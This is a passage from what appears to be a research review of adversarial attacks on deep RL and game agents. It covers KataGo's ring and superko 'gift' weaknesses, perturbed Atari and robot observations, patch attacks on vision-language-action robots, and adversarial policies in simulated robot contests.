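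This result suggests that the network was capable of learning a better rule and lacked only the examples. But it isn't specific evidence that the network miscounts liberties, because almost any theory would predict that practice on a type of position improves play in it. Even after the improvement, newly trained attackers still won with other rings.

### A Go program without convolutions

Wu's explanation is that convolutional networks learn the faulty rule easily because they handle information locally, and that training doesn't correct it because rings are rare. Tseng and colleagues tested the first claim by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer. This kind of network divides its input into patches and can compare every patch with every other in a single layer, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said beforehand that he didn't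 know whether a transformer would do better.

The transformer had 16 layers and divided the board into patches of 2 × 2 points. Tseng and colleagues trained it only on games that transformers had played against themselves, so it could not have copied the weakness from a convolutional program. Training took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that at 65,536 visits a move, the program would rate slightly above the highest human rating on record. A version with the same number of visits, spread over many parallel searches, won two of three games against professionals.

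The fine-tuned version of the original cyclic attacker still beat this transformer program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Without extra training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and he found this attack the easiest to carry out of those he copied in that project.

The transformer seems to make much the same mistake as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues built a ring position on an 11 × 11 board that was winning for Black. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. More search mostly corrected the error, and at 2,048 visits the estimate for the intact ring was 6.5%.

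As a control, they also trained a smaller convolutional network in the same way. It lost heavily to the attacker that had trained against the transformer, so this attacker was not exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and their vulnerability grew as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which suggests the transformer may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

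The attack still worked on 13 × 13 boards. If the transformer failed because 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring, it should have done much better on boards that small. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might still avoid the problem.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that the weakness can occur without convolution, which refutes the part of Wu's account that attributes these programs' failures to local processing. But it doesn't show that KataGo counts liberties correctly on rings. A transformer can also learn to pass counts between neighbouring patches, if that is the easiest rule that fits its training games. Nor does the experiment weaken the part of Wu's account about scarce data, because self-play gave the transformer no more reason to learn about large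 rings than it gave KataGo.

Another of the transformer's losses supports that part more directly. In one of the professional games, Ryan Li chose the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening, and the transformer misplayed it and never recovered. According to *Vision transformer*, KataGo once had the same weakness, and its developers corrected it by adding hand-made positions to the training games. The transformer's training did not include those positions. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the transformer won.

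Transformers have improved at Go since this experiment. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, the release notes for a May 2026 version of KataGo, lists experimental support for training them. The Go analysis service AI Sensei has since adopted KataGo's strongest transformer network, and its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results for rings, so it isn't evidence that the newer networks have lost the weakness.

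### Mixing the two designs

Network design still seems to matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The paper is a later version of the hybrid-network study that Tseng and colleagues mention, and neither of its two authors named Wu is KataGo's developer. For full-size Go, Ju and colleagues trained a ten-block ResTNet and a ten-block convolutional network on the same million games by strong human players on Tygem, an online Go server.

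They then took 24 openings from the original attacker's games against KataGo, each with a ring already on the board, and had each network play the attacker 30 times from every opening. The attacker beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time but ResTNet only 23.91% of the time. Since both networks had trained on the same games, the difference must come from their design. ResTNet also predicted whether a stone could escape from a ladder with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

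The researchers also had each network predict, on a scale from −1 to 1, which player would own each point on the board at the end of the attacker's games. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. A network that output 0 for every point would have an error of 1, so ResTNet's predictions were no longer confidently wrong, but they were still poor.

These results don't show that ResTNet would resist an attacker trained to beat it. The attacker had learned to beat KataGo, and nobody trained a new one against ResTNet. Against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games, albeit from an empty board, but it won most games after fine-tuning.

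The convolutional network's result may be more informative, because the network never trained by self-play and still lost most of its games from ring positions. It also can't have copied the weakness from Go programs, unless their moves were among the human games it learned from. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may reflect poor play in general, but its high error in predicting ownership suggests that it misjudged the rings themselves. Ordinary games between people, in which large rings are also rare, may therefore be enough to produce the weakness. This is evidence that scarce data causes the weakness and that self-play isn't necessary for it.

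### The gift attack

A different attack on KataGo does not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had by then spent a year training on some ring positions. To encourage exploration, they started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet converged on rings. The new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate this network is superhuman. Training the attacker took about 6% as much computation as training the network.

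The attack depends on a rule against repetition. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, since otherwise players could capture and recapture the same stones for ever. Under the strict version, called positional superko, the ban applies even if it is now the other player's turn. The attack goes as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone in a gap in the attacker's position, and adds a second stone beside it for no good reason.
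2. The attacker captures both stones by playing one stone of its own.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would recreate the board as it stood before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. The attacker uses the delay to give its group a second protected empty point, and a group that should have died is now safe.

KataGo could avoid the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the attacker has to answer, which would change the board and make the recapture legal. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

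*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one game in detail. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and then repeated the offer several times. A gift at move 344 brought a whole group back to life, and another at move 366 decided the game.

Even without the superko rule, KataGo would gain nothing from the gift. It had trained under superko rules, and its input marks moves that the rule currently forbids. But the recapture becomes illegal only after the attacker has taken the two stones, so the network has to predict the ban when it gives them up.

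Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the repetition rule. He points out that the choice of version makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, but the moves usually happen in a different order that makes sending two stones harmless. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and overgeneralised to the rare case in which the rule changes the result.

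The mistake involves only two or three moves, so search corrects it much more easily than it corrects misjudged rings. The attacker's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine copied the attack only when KataGo examined a single position per move, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. He suspects that KataGo has to search the area enough to choose a move there, but not enough to find what follows. That balance is hard for a person to strike, whereas the cyclic attack works better the less KataGo examines the ring.

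The gift attacker won no games against the older KataGo network that the original cyclic attack targeted, even when that network examined only four positions per move. But Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions the gift attacker creates. As with rings, an attack can fail to transfer between networks that share the underlying error.

The gift attack is a problem for Wu's counting account if the account is meant to explain all of KataGo's failures, because it involves no large group and no information from across the board. But the attack fits the broader idea behind the account well. In both cases, the network seems to have learned a rule that is right in nearly every training game, and the exceptions were too rare to correct it. The pass attack may be another example, since only a small share of KataGo's training games used the exact scoring rules it exploited.

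### Can the developers just patch it?

Large rings hardly ever matter in real games, and the repetition rule matters even less, so these failures may seem like curiosities. Once KataGo's developers know about a failure, they can add examples of it to the training games, as they did with the Flying Dagger. In February 2024 they added positions from the gift attacker's games. That attacker had previously won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but it won none of 200 games against a KataGo network from May 2024 at the same number of visits.

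This attitude is reasonable for somebody who uses KataGo to study Go, but less reasonable as a claim about how many failures remain. Wu notes that there are an enormous number of kinds of ring fight. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and with or without a protected space of its own. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and either side may have stones that it can capture and recapture. Just ten such distinctions with two options each would give 1,024 kinds.

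Wu thinks self-play explores the normal kinds of fight reasonably well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An attacker probably finds one or two of the weak spots, more or less at random, and then concentrates on those. It has no reason to look for others, so its games are weak evidence of how many there are.

The attackers' behaviour is consistent with this view. Tseng and colleagues trained one cyclic attacker against the December 2023 network that always built almost the same shape inside the ring. They suspect that the positions added to KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit and pushed the attacker towards a narrower trick. After KataGo had also trained on positions from that attacker, they trained a new attacker that won with larger, longer rings. A person would see all of these as the same trick, and anyone who knows how to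 stop one can almost certainly stop the rest.

So a patch shows that KataGo can learn a particular exception, but it is little evidence about positions that nobody has searched. For example, KataGo had presumably had the flaw behind the gift attack for years, and the researchers found it only because they started an attacker from an unusual point and trained it for nearly 1,900 GPU-days. A successful patch would be much stronger evidence if it also protected KataGo against kinds of ring not among the added positions.

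Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The difficulty is finding enough different attacks, or getting the program to learn more from each one.

### A rival to the general view, or a version of it?

If the general view is only that training for average performance leaves rare mistakes uncorrected, Wu's account is a version of it that also specifies the mistake in one case. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the faulty liberty count would be a useful but non-robust feature.

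This view conflicts more with the theories that trace adversarial examples to many tiny changes adding up, or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Those theories imply errors close to almost every input. If Wu is right, KataGo's errors should be concentrated in kinds of position that people can describe, and it should play reliably elsewhere. The evidence from Go favours this view. KataGo copes with nearly all the strange positions that amateurs create, and the attackers that beat it at high visit counts all relied on rings.

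KataGo doesn't seem to be sensitive to small changes as such. In the edited positions, changing a single stone moved the transformer's estimate from 1.7% to 79.9%. This resembles the small change that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, but the stone mattered because of its effect on the ring. When Wang and colleagues made a similarly small change next to a ring that was already broken, they found nothing unusual in the two channels.

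Wu's account is compatible with the self-play view, because self-play can determine which positions are rare and the learned rule determines what the network does in them. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network suggests that games from other sources can leave the same gap. If scarce data is the main cause, other agents should fail wherever their own training data was scarce, in ways that differ between tasks. The theories based on small changes predict more uniform failures, in which slightly altering what an agent observes defeats it even in situations it has practised constantly.

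## Whether agents fail when their observations are slightly altered

Atari agents are a good test of the theories based on small changes. An agent trained on Pong has seen millions of nearly identical screens, so a lack of training can't easily explain a failure on one of them. If a tiny change to the screen still makes the agent fail, its network probably has the same weakness as an image classifier.

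### Tiny changes to Atari screens

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN learns how much reward each action will lead to, while A3C and TRPO learn the probabilities of actions directly. The agents saw the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1.

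The researchers altered every frame with the gradient method that had made a network misclassify a panda as a gibbon. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Agents trained with each of the three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN agents most of all. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported the same weakness in A3C agents playing Pong at about the same time.

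Scores fell even further when the attacker made large changes to a few pixels, within the same total budget. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one. This is less like the panda example, because a second ball might mislead a person too.

Huang and colleagues also calculated the changes using one agent and applied them to another agent's observations. The attack was weaker when the two agents had trained with the same algorithm from different starting weights, and weaker still when they had trained with different algorithms, but it still lowered scores considerably in most games. Agents that learn the same game in different ways therefore seem to have similar weaknesses, as image classifiers do.

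Later attackers needed even smaller changes. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) describes an attacker with one part that uses reinforcement learning to find the most harmful wrong action at each moment, and another that uses the victim's weights to calculate a change that produces that action. By changing each pixel by at most 0.0002, the attacker lowered a DQN agent's score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. That limit is about a twentieth of the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can store. Random noise of the same size had no effect. In each of 13 combinations of game and algorithm, the attacker removed more than two-thirds of the score.

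### Choosing when to attack

Changing an agent's action matters only if it lowers the agent's reward, whereas an attack on a classifier succeeds if the label changes. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps along a path, ten of them beside a drop. A wrong action beside the drop ends the run, while a wrong action anywhere else doesn't affect the reward. Each observation the attacker alters has a 20% chance of making the robot take a wrong action.

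| Steps attacked | Robot's chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| The 90 safe steps | 100% |
| 10 steps chosen at random | 82% |
| The 10 steps beside the drop | 11% |
| All 100 steps | 11% |

Suppose each attack has a 20% chance of changing a robot's action. Attacks on the robot's 90 safe steps change 18 actions on average but do no harm. Beside a drop, however, the robot has to survive ten attacks in a row, and its chance of doing so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A classifier under the same attack on 100 images would still label about 80 of them correctly. An agent can therefore fail most of the time even though each attack usually fails, and an attacker who picks the right moments needs to attack only rarely.

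Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a simple way to pick those moments. They measured how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst:

c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

The attacker measured c, the gap between the agent's probabilities of choosing its most and least preferred actions. In Pong, c is small while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle. The attacker waited until c passed a threshold, then altered the frame to make the agent choose its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the frames did as much damage as attacking all of them. The method uses the agent's confidence to identify critical moments, so it would work less well against an agent that is confident when its choice of action doesn't matter.

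In another experiment, an attacker tried to lead agents to a particular state. The attacker used a model that predicts future frames to compare 2,000 possible sequences of actions, and refined the ones that ended closest to the target. It then altered the current frame to make the agent take the first action in the resulting plan, and planned again from the new position. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the future harder to predict.

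Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games they tested. Since A3C usually plays better, they suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. But they compared only two algorithms, which also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show this.

### A formal model of false observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave these attacks the mathematical form that most later work uses. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent a different state ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted alterations. The agent picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), its policy for the state it sees, but the environment responds according to that action and the true state s.

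Their smallest example has three states and two actions, A and B. The right action is B in state 1 and A in states 2 and 3. A right action earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always acts correctly collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

If the attacker can show the agent any state, it can show state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent then always picks the wrong action and scores 0. An agent that ignores what it sees and flips a coin scores 50, because the attacker can't influence it. So the best policy without an attacker can be the worst one under attack, and acting at random can help.

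There may also be no best policy. An agent that always plays A scores 100 points if it starts in state 2 or 3, because it moves back and forth between them, but 0 if it starts in state 1, because it never leaves. The coin-flipper scores 50 from every state. No policy is best from all three, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage:

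loss of value ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward, and D is the most that a permitted alteration can change the agent's action probabilities. In the example, D is multiplied by 19,802. The agent can lose at most 100 points, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.005. The result is more useful as a guide to training, since it implies that an agent is safe if it acts almost identically on all permitted alterations of a state.

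They trained DQN agents to do this for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. An ordinary agent's score under attack fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The specially trained agents scored 21 and 1,232 under attack, almost the same as without one. In Pong and Freeway, they could prove that no change within this limit would have altered any of the agent's actions in the test games. These agents are counterexamples to the claim that every deep reinforcement learning agent is vulnerable to small changes, though the proof covers only two games and changes within this limit. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the newest defences, based on generative models, can cope with attacks of this kind even when they make large changes.

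Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the three-state example is misleading because a small alteration almost never changes which action is right in complex tasks. If it never does, the ordinary best policy is also the best policy under attack. That follows almost immediately from the assumption, so their argument depends on whether exceptions are rare. They plausibly are in Atari, because changing each pixel by 1/255 doesn't change where a ball appears on the screen.

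On their account, agents fail because training reduces the average error in what the network learns, while robustness requires reducing the largest error. This is a more precise version of the complaint that training for average performance leaves rare mistakes uncorrected. Their account also implies that agents can be made robust without playing worse under ordinary conditions.

### Robots without cameras

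Testing agents that receive no images can show whether the weakness comes from vision. Researchers often use simulated robots that learn to walk or run from a list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. Zhang and colleagues altered the 376 numbers that a simulated humanoid receives, and its score fell from 5,271 to 884, whereas random noise did not lower the score.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues later used a stronger attacker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). The attacker was trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen victim, as adversarial opponents are, and had no access to the victim's weights. The table compares it with the two-part attacker from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, which uses its victim's weights. The budget is the largest change the attacker can make to each number in the observation after rescaling.

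| Robot | Numbers observed | Budget | Score without attack | Random noise | Attacker without weights | Attacker with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |

Earlier attacks had mostly made the robots stop. The negative scores mean that the attackers made them move in the wrong direction.

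These results rule out image recognition as the only source of the problem. They also fit the linear theory of adversarial examples fairly well, which predicts that an aligned change is about √n times as effective as a random one of the same size, where n is the number of inputs. This ratio is 168 for an Atari agent, which receives 28,224 pixel values, and only 3.3 for Hopper, which has 11 inputs. An attack on Hopper should therefore need a much larger budget than an attack on Pong, and the budgets were 0.075 for Hopper and 0.0002 for Pong. The comparison is loose, because a rescaled joint angle and a pixel's brightness are different quantities.

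### Fooled networks and false information

It is still unclear whether the robots failed because the network responded badly to a harmless change or because the attacker gave it false information that would mislead any controller.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the second possibility with an agent that has no neural network. It moves around a small grid, looks up the best move for each square in a table, and normally reaches its goal. When an attacker reports that the agent is one square away from its true position, it repeatedly walks into a trap. Its moves are correct for the reported squares, so a person with the same false information and no memory would do no better. Under the wide definition, this isn't an adversarial example, because the right answer isn't clear from the input.

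Memory helps in this case. A policy that tracked its past observations and actions collected almost the full reward, though the researchers had computed it to beat that particular attacker. Memory alone was not enough for the Ant robot, which scored −513 under attack when its network had memory but only ordinary training.

Better-trained robot agents that faced the same attack budget help to separate the two causes. A HalfCheetah trained to act similarly on similar readings scored 3,632 without an attack, about half the ordinary agent's score. It scored 3,028 against the attacker without weights and 2,512 against the attacker with weights. It had no memory, so the altered readings must still have contained enough information for it to run in the right direction. Most of the ordinary HalfCheetah's collapse therefore came from what its network had learned. The cause is less clear for Hopper,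 because even the best agents in these experiments lost more than half their score, and some of that loss may be unavoidable.

### Directions shared between games

Weaknesses shared by agents trained on different games would be stronger evidence of a common cause than transfer within one game. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested for them with DQN-type agents in six Atari games. The attacker calculated a harmful change for a single frame of one game, then added it to every frame of a different game. One method of calculating the change searched for the smallest one that altered the agent's action, and a second also favoured changes concentrated in fewer pixels.

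The table shows the share of its score that each agent lost, where 1 means it did as badly as an agent that always takes the worst action.

| Game under attack | Random noise | Smallest change, from another game | Concentrated change, from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
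| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The effect appears in all six games with concentrated changes, but with the smallest changes it is no greater than that of random noise in three of them. So agents share some harmful directions, but how many depends heavily on the method.

JamesBond also shows that an attack with a weaker effect on individual actions can do more harm overall. The agent lost only 0.10 of its score when the attack calculated a new concentrated change for every frame, but 0.61 when it reused one change from another frame of the game. The new changes produced a variety of wrong actions, whereas the reused change kept pushing the agent towards one action, which prevented it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

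Korkmaz concludes that the games share non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described in photographs. But Pong and CrazyClimber look very different, and it is hard to say what useful pattern they would share. The agents also had nearly the same network design, input format and training algorithm, any of which could instead explain why they are sensitive in the same directions. Korkmaz found similar results with several variants of DQN, but these algorithms are closely related. A network with random weights would be a useful control, since it has learned no features from any game. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the finding instead as a sign that the policies are approximately linear, which is closer to Goodfellow and colleagues' theory.

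The shared changes also worked on agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist attacks. A change calculated on an ordinary Pong agent made a resistant Pong agent lose its entire score. This is consistent with the proof for Pong, because Korkmaz limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel, so some pixels could change by more than 1/255.

### Rotated and brightened screens

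Agents also fail on changes that are not calculated to harm them. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, rotated, shifted, blurred and brightened the screen without using any information about the agent. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees cut an ordinary agent's score by 99.7%. Shifting it by one pixel in each direction cut the score by 98.5%, about as much as a calculated attack did.

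A person would hardly notice the rotation or the shift, but the agent had never trained on such pictures because an Atari emulator always draws the screen in exactly the same place. These failures therefore resemble KataGo's trouble with rings more than the failures caused by tiny calculated changes do, and a lack of training data could explain them.

Korkmaz also argues that training agents to resist calculated attacks makes them less robust to natural changes. Over a wide range of brightness increases, an agent trained this way lost nearly all its score, while an ordinary agent lost very little. The proposed reason is that calculated attacks mostly alter fine detail, so training against them doesn't protect against changes to the image's coarse structure.

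The evidence that agents trained to resist adversarial changes are generally more fragile to other changes is mixed. The direct comparison covers two games, and at most settings both ordinary and resistant agents failed almost completely, which leaves little difference to measure. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent was the more fragile one under blurring, which removed 98.3% of its score but only 0.3% of the score of an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. The results show that resistance to one kind of small change may not carry over to another, but they don't show that resistant agents are more fragile in general.

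### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The best-studied open model, OpenVLA, learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Attackers usually place a small patch with a calculated pattern in the camera's view. Unlike faint noise, the patch is visible, but it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

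*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that such a patch made OpenVLA fail every task in a standard set of simulated tests when the attacker had the model's weights. The model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one, so covering part of the view accounts for only a small part of the increase in failures. A printed patch also worked on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

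Errors don't always compound in these robots. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes an older patch attack that pushed the robot off course only briefly, and the robot usually recovered. A robot that keeps looking at the scene can correct a mistake, so an attacker has to keep misleading it as the view changes. The paper's new attack did this better, even though the attacker had calculated the patch from only the first part of the task. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies effects that persist after the patch is gone.

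Older patches were also hard to use against models other than OpenVLA. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) attributes this to the strict requirements of the earlier methods. It tests a more general attack on both OpenVLA and a later version of it, as well as on π0, another model trained on demonstrations.

These models learned by imitation, so their failures don't depend on rewards or self-play. This supports the view that observation attacks exploit something about deep networks or their training data, rather than something specific to reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes the problem better or worse. Testing that would require training one copy of the same model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then exposing both to the same attacker.

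### What the attacker needs

Most of these attacks would be difficult to carry out. A change of 0.0002 per pixel disappears when the image is stored in 8 bits, so the attacker has to alter the pixel values after the camera records them and before they reach the network. For a robot's joint readings, the attacker needs similar access to the sensors' signals. An attacker with that much control could often do more damage by sending commands straight to the motors.

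Recent work has reduced what the attacker has to know, but the attacker still needs access to the victim's observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker that learns only from recordings of the task performed safely, without the victim's weights or any practice against it. This attacker must read and rewrite the victim's observations at every step. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also alters the agents' observations directly, and one of the attacks it uses for comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 work.

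Defenders also get information that they might not have in practice. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent is given the attacker's budget, or an upper limit on it, during training, and the training uses the true states as well as the altered ones.

Like Gleave and colleagues, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) consider tampering with an agent's input impractical in many real applications. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) object similarly to attacks that assume full control of the environment. Both teams were promoting a rival method, in which the attacker controls another agent in the victim's environment, but the objection is sound for every attack described here except the printed patch.

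## Whether trained opponents defeat agents in other games and tasks

If opponents that follow the rules can beat most agents using little compute, KataGo's defeats are not unusual. The earliest evidence, from simulated robots, predates the attacks on KataGo.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots that other researchers had trained in pairs in a physics simulator. Each robot receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. There were four tasks:

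- Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots;
- You Shall Not Pass, in which one humanoid runs for a finish line and another tries to block it;
- Sumo Humans, in which a humanoid wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen;
- Sumo Ants, the same contest between four-legged robots.

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each match.

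In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. The attacker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and it beat the median victim more often than the best ordinary opponent did.

In Sumo Humans, the attacker loses at once if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle the attacker. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Overall, it clearly worked in two of the four tasks and against one victim in a third. The failures are weak evidence of robustness, because a different attacker or longer training might have succeeded.

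### Why the robots fell

The opponent might have won just by physically blocking the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to the opponent by replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the opponent won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent | Runner is blind to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
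| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

When blinded, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but the attacker could almost never beat it. The attacker therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, not by physically blocking it. More information never makes an ideal reasoner do worse, so the runner must be using the information badly.

This failure resembles the mislabelled panda more than KataGo's failure does. The attacker's limb positions on the ground have almost no bearing on how the runner should run, just as faint noise has no bearing on whether a photograph shows a panda. In Go, the attacker's stones do matter, because they surround the ring and capture it. KataGo would still lose the ring if it couldn't see them. Both attacks count as adversarial policies, but they exploit quite different mistakes.

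Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation, since the runner had presumably never met an opponent that lay down. Gleave and colleagues tested this with an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo tasks, so unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough to defeat the agents in those games. The result in Kick and Defend is less clear, because these opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

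The researchers also recorded the activations of the victims' networks during matches against an ordinary opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and calculated how probable the activations were against other opponents. The trained attacker produced the least probable activations, which the researchers take as a sign that it pushes the network outside the conditions it trained on. But the random opponent produced activations that were only slightly more probable, and it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations therefore can't be enough to cause the failure, though they may accompany it.

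Their last test concerned the theories that attribute the vulnerability to high-dimensional inputs. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers a sumo humanoid observes and 15 of those an ant observes, and the attack did much better against humanoids, as these theories predict. But the comparison covers only two bodies, and the four-legged ant is also harder to topple. Under the linear theory's square-root rule, going from 15 inputs to 24 would make a calculated change only about 26% more effective relative to a random one.

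These tests can't show whether the vulnerability comes from deep learning or from self-play, because every victim used a neural network and trained by self-play. The victims also played well below human level. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker in such tasks can often win by changing the victim's movements only slightly. A running robot is always close to falling, but an attacker in Go has to make the victim choose a wrong move.

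### A replica of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked much stronger agents. Their attacker searches much as the KataGo attackers do, using the victim's policy to predict its replies. In games with hidden cards, it also works out how likely each possible hand is, given the victim's actions so far.

The victims in Go were two replicas of AlphaZero that had learned their value estimates differently. Each examined 800 positions per move. The stronger replica won about 77% of its games against the other, but it lost more often to the opponent trained to attack it. Its attacker won roughly 40% of games, while the weaker replica's attacker won only about 20%.

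That comparison became doubtful when the researchers trained the attacker in stages, against a victim whose search grew from 1 position a move to 800. They report that this raised the result to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing a graph in the same paper, give 90% against the victim without search and 65% against it at 800 positions. By either account, the first attackers were much weaker than they could have been, so the gap between 20% and 40% may only reflect how easily each attacker's training got started.

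It is also unclear whether this attacker found a distinct exploit. The paper gives its win rates but doesn't describe how it wins or test it against people or other programs. The cyclic attacker counts as exploiting a specific weakness because it loses to novices, but this attacker could have won by playing Go well and knowing how its opponent tended to reply. Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim at 800 positions was at least as good as a top-200 professional, so winning this way would have been difficult but possible.

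Timbers and colleagues also used their method in poker, the board game Scotland Yard and several smaller games, but these experiments provide little evidence about deep agents. Most of the victims moved at random, followed a fixed rule such as always calling, or played a rough equilibrium strategy calculated without deep learning. The researchers used them to check the method against known answers. The strongest victim was Slumbot, a no-limit poker program also built without deep learning. It lost 1.26 big blinds a hand, more than a player who always folds would lose.

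One of the checks shows that exploitability is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In Leduc poker, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a crude equilibrium strategy has 1.01. The attacker took noticeably longer to learn to beat the equilibrium strategy, because it had to counter more complicated play.

### Adding harmless stones

A different way to look for mistakes is to alter the position instead of playing towards it. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added stones that make no difference to the game and checked whether a program still found the right move. Their procedure has three steps:

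1. Take a position from a recorded game and add one or two stones inside territory that a player already controls.
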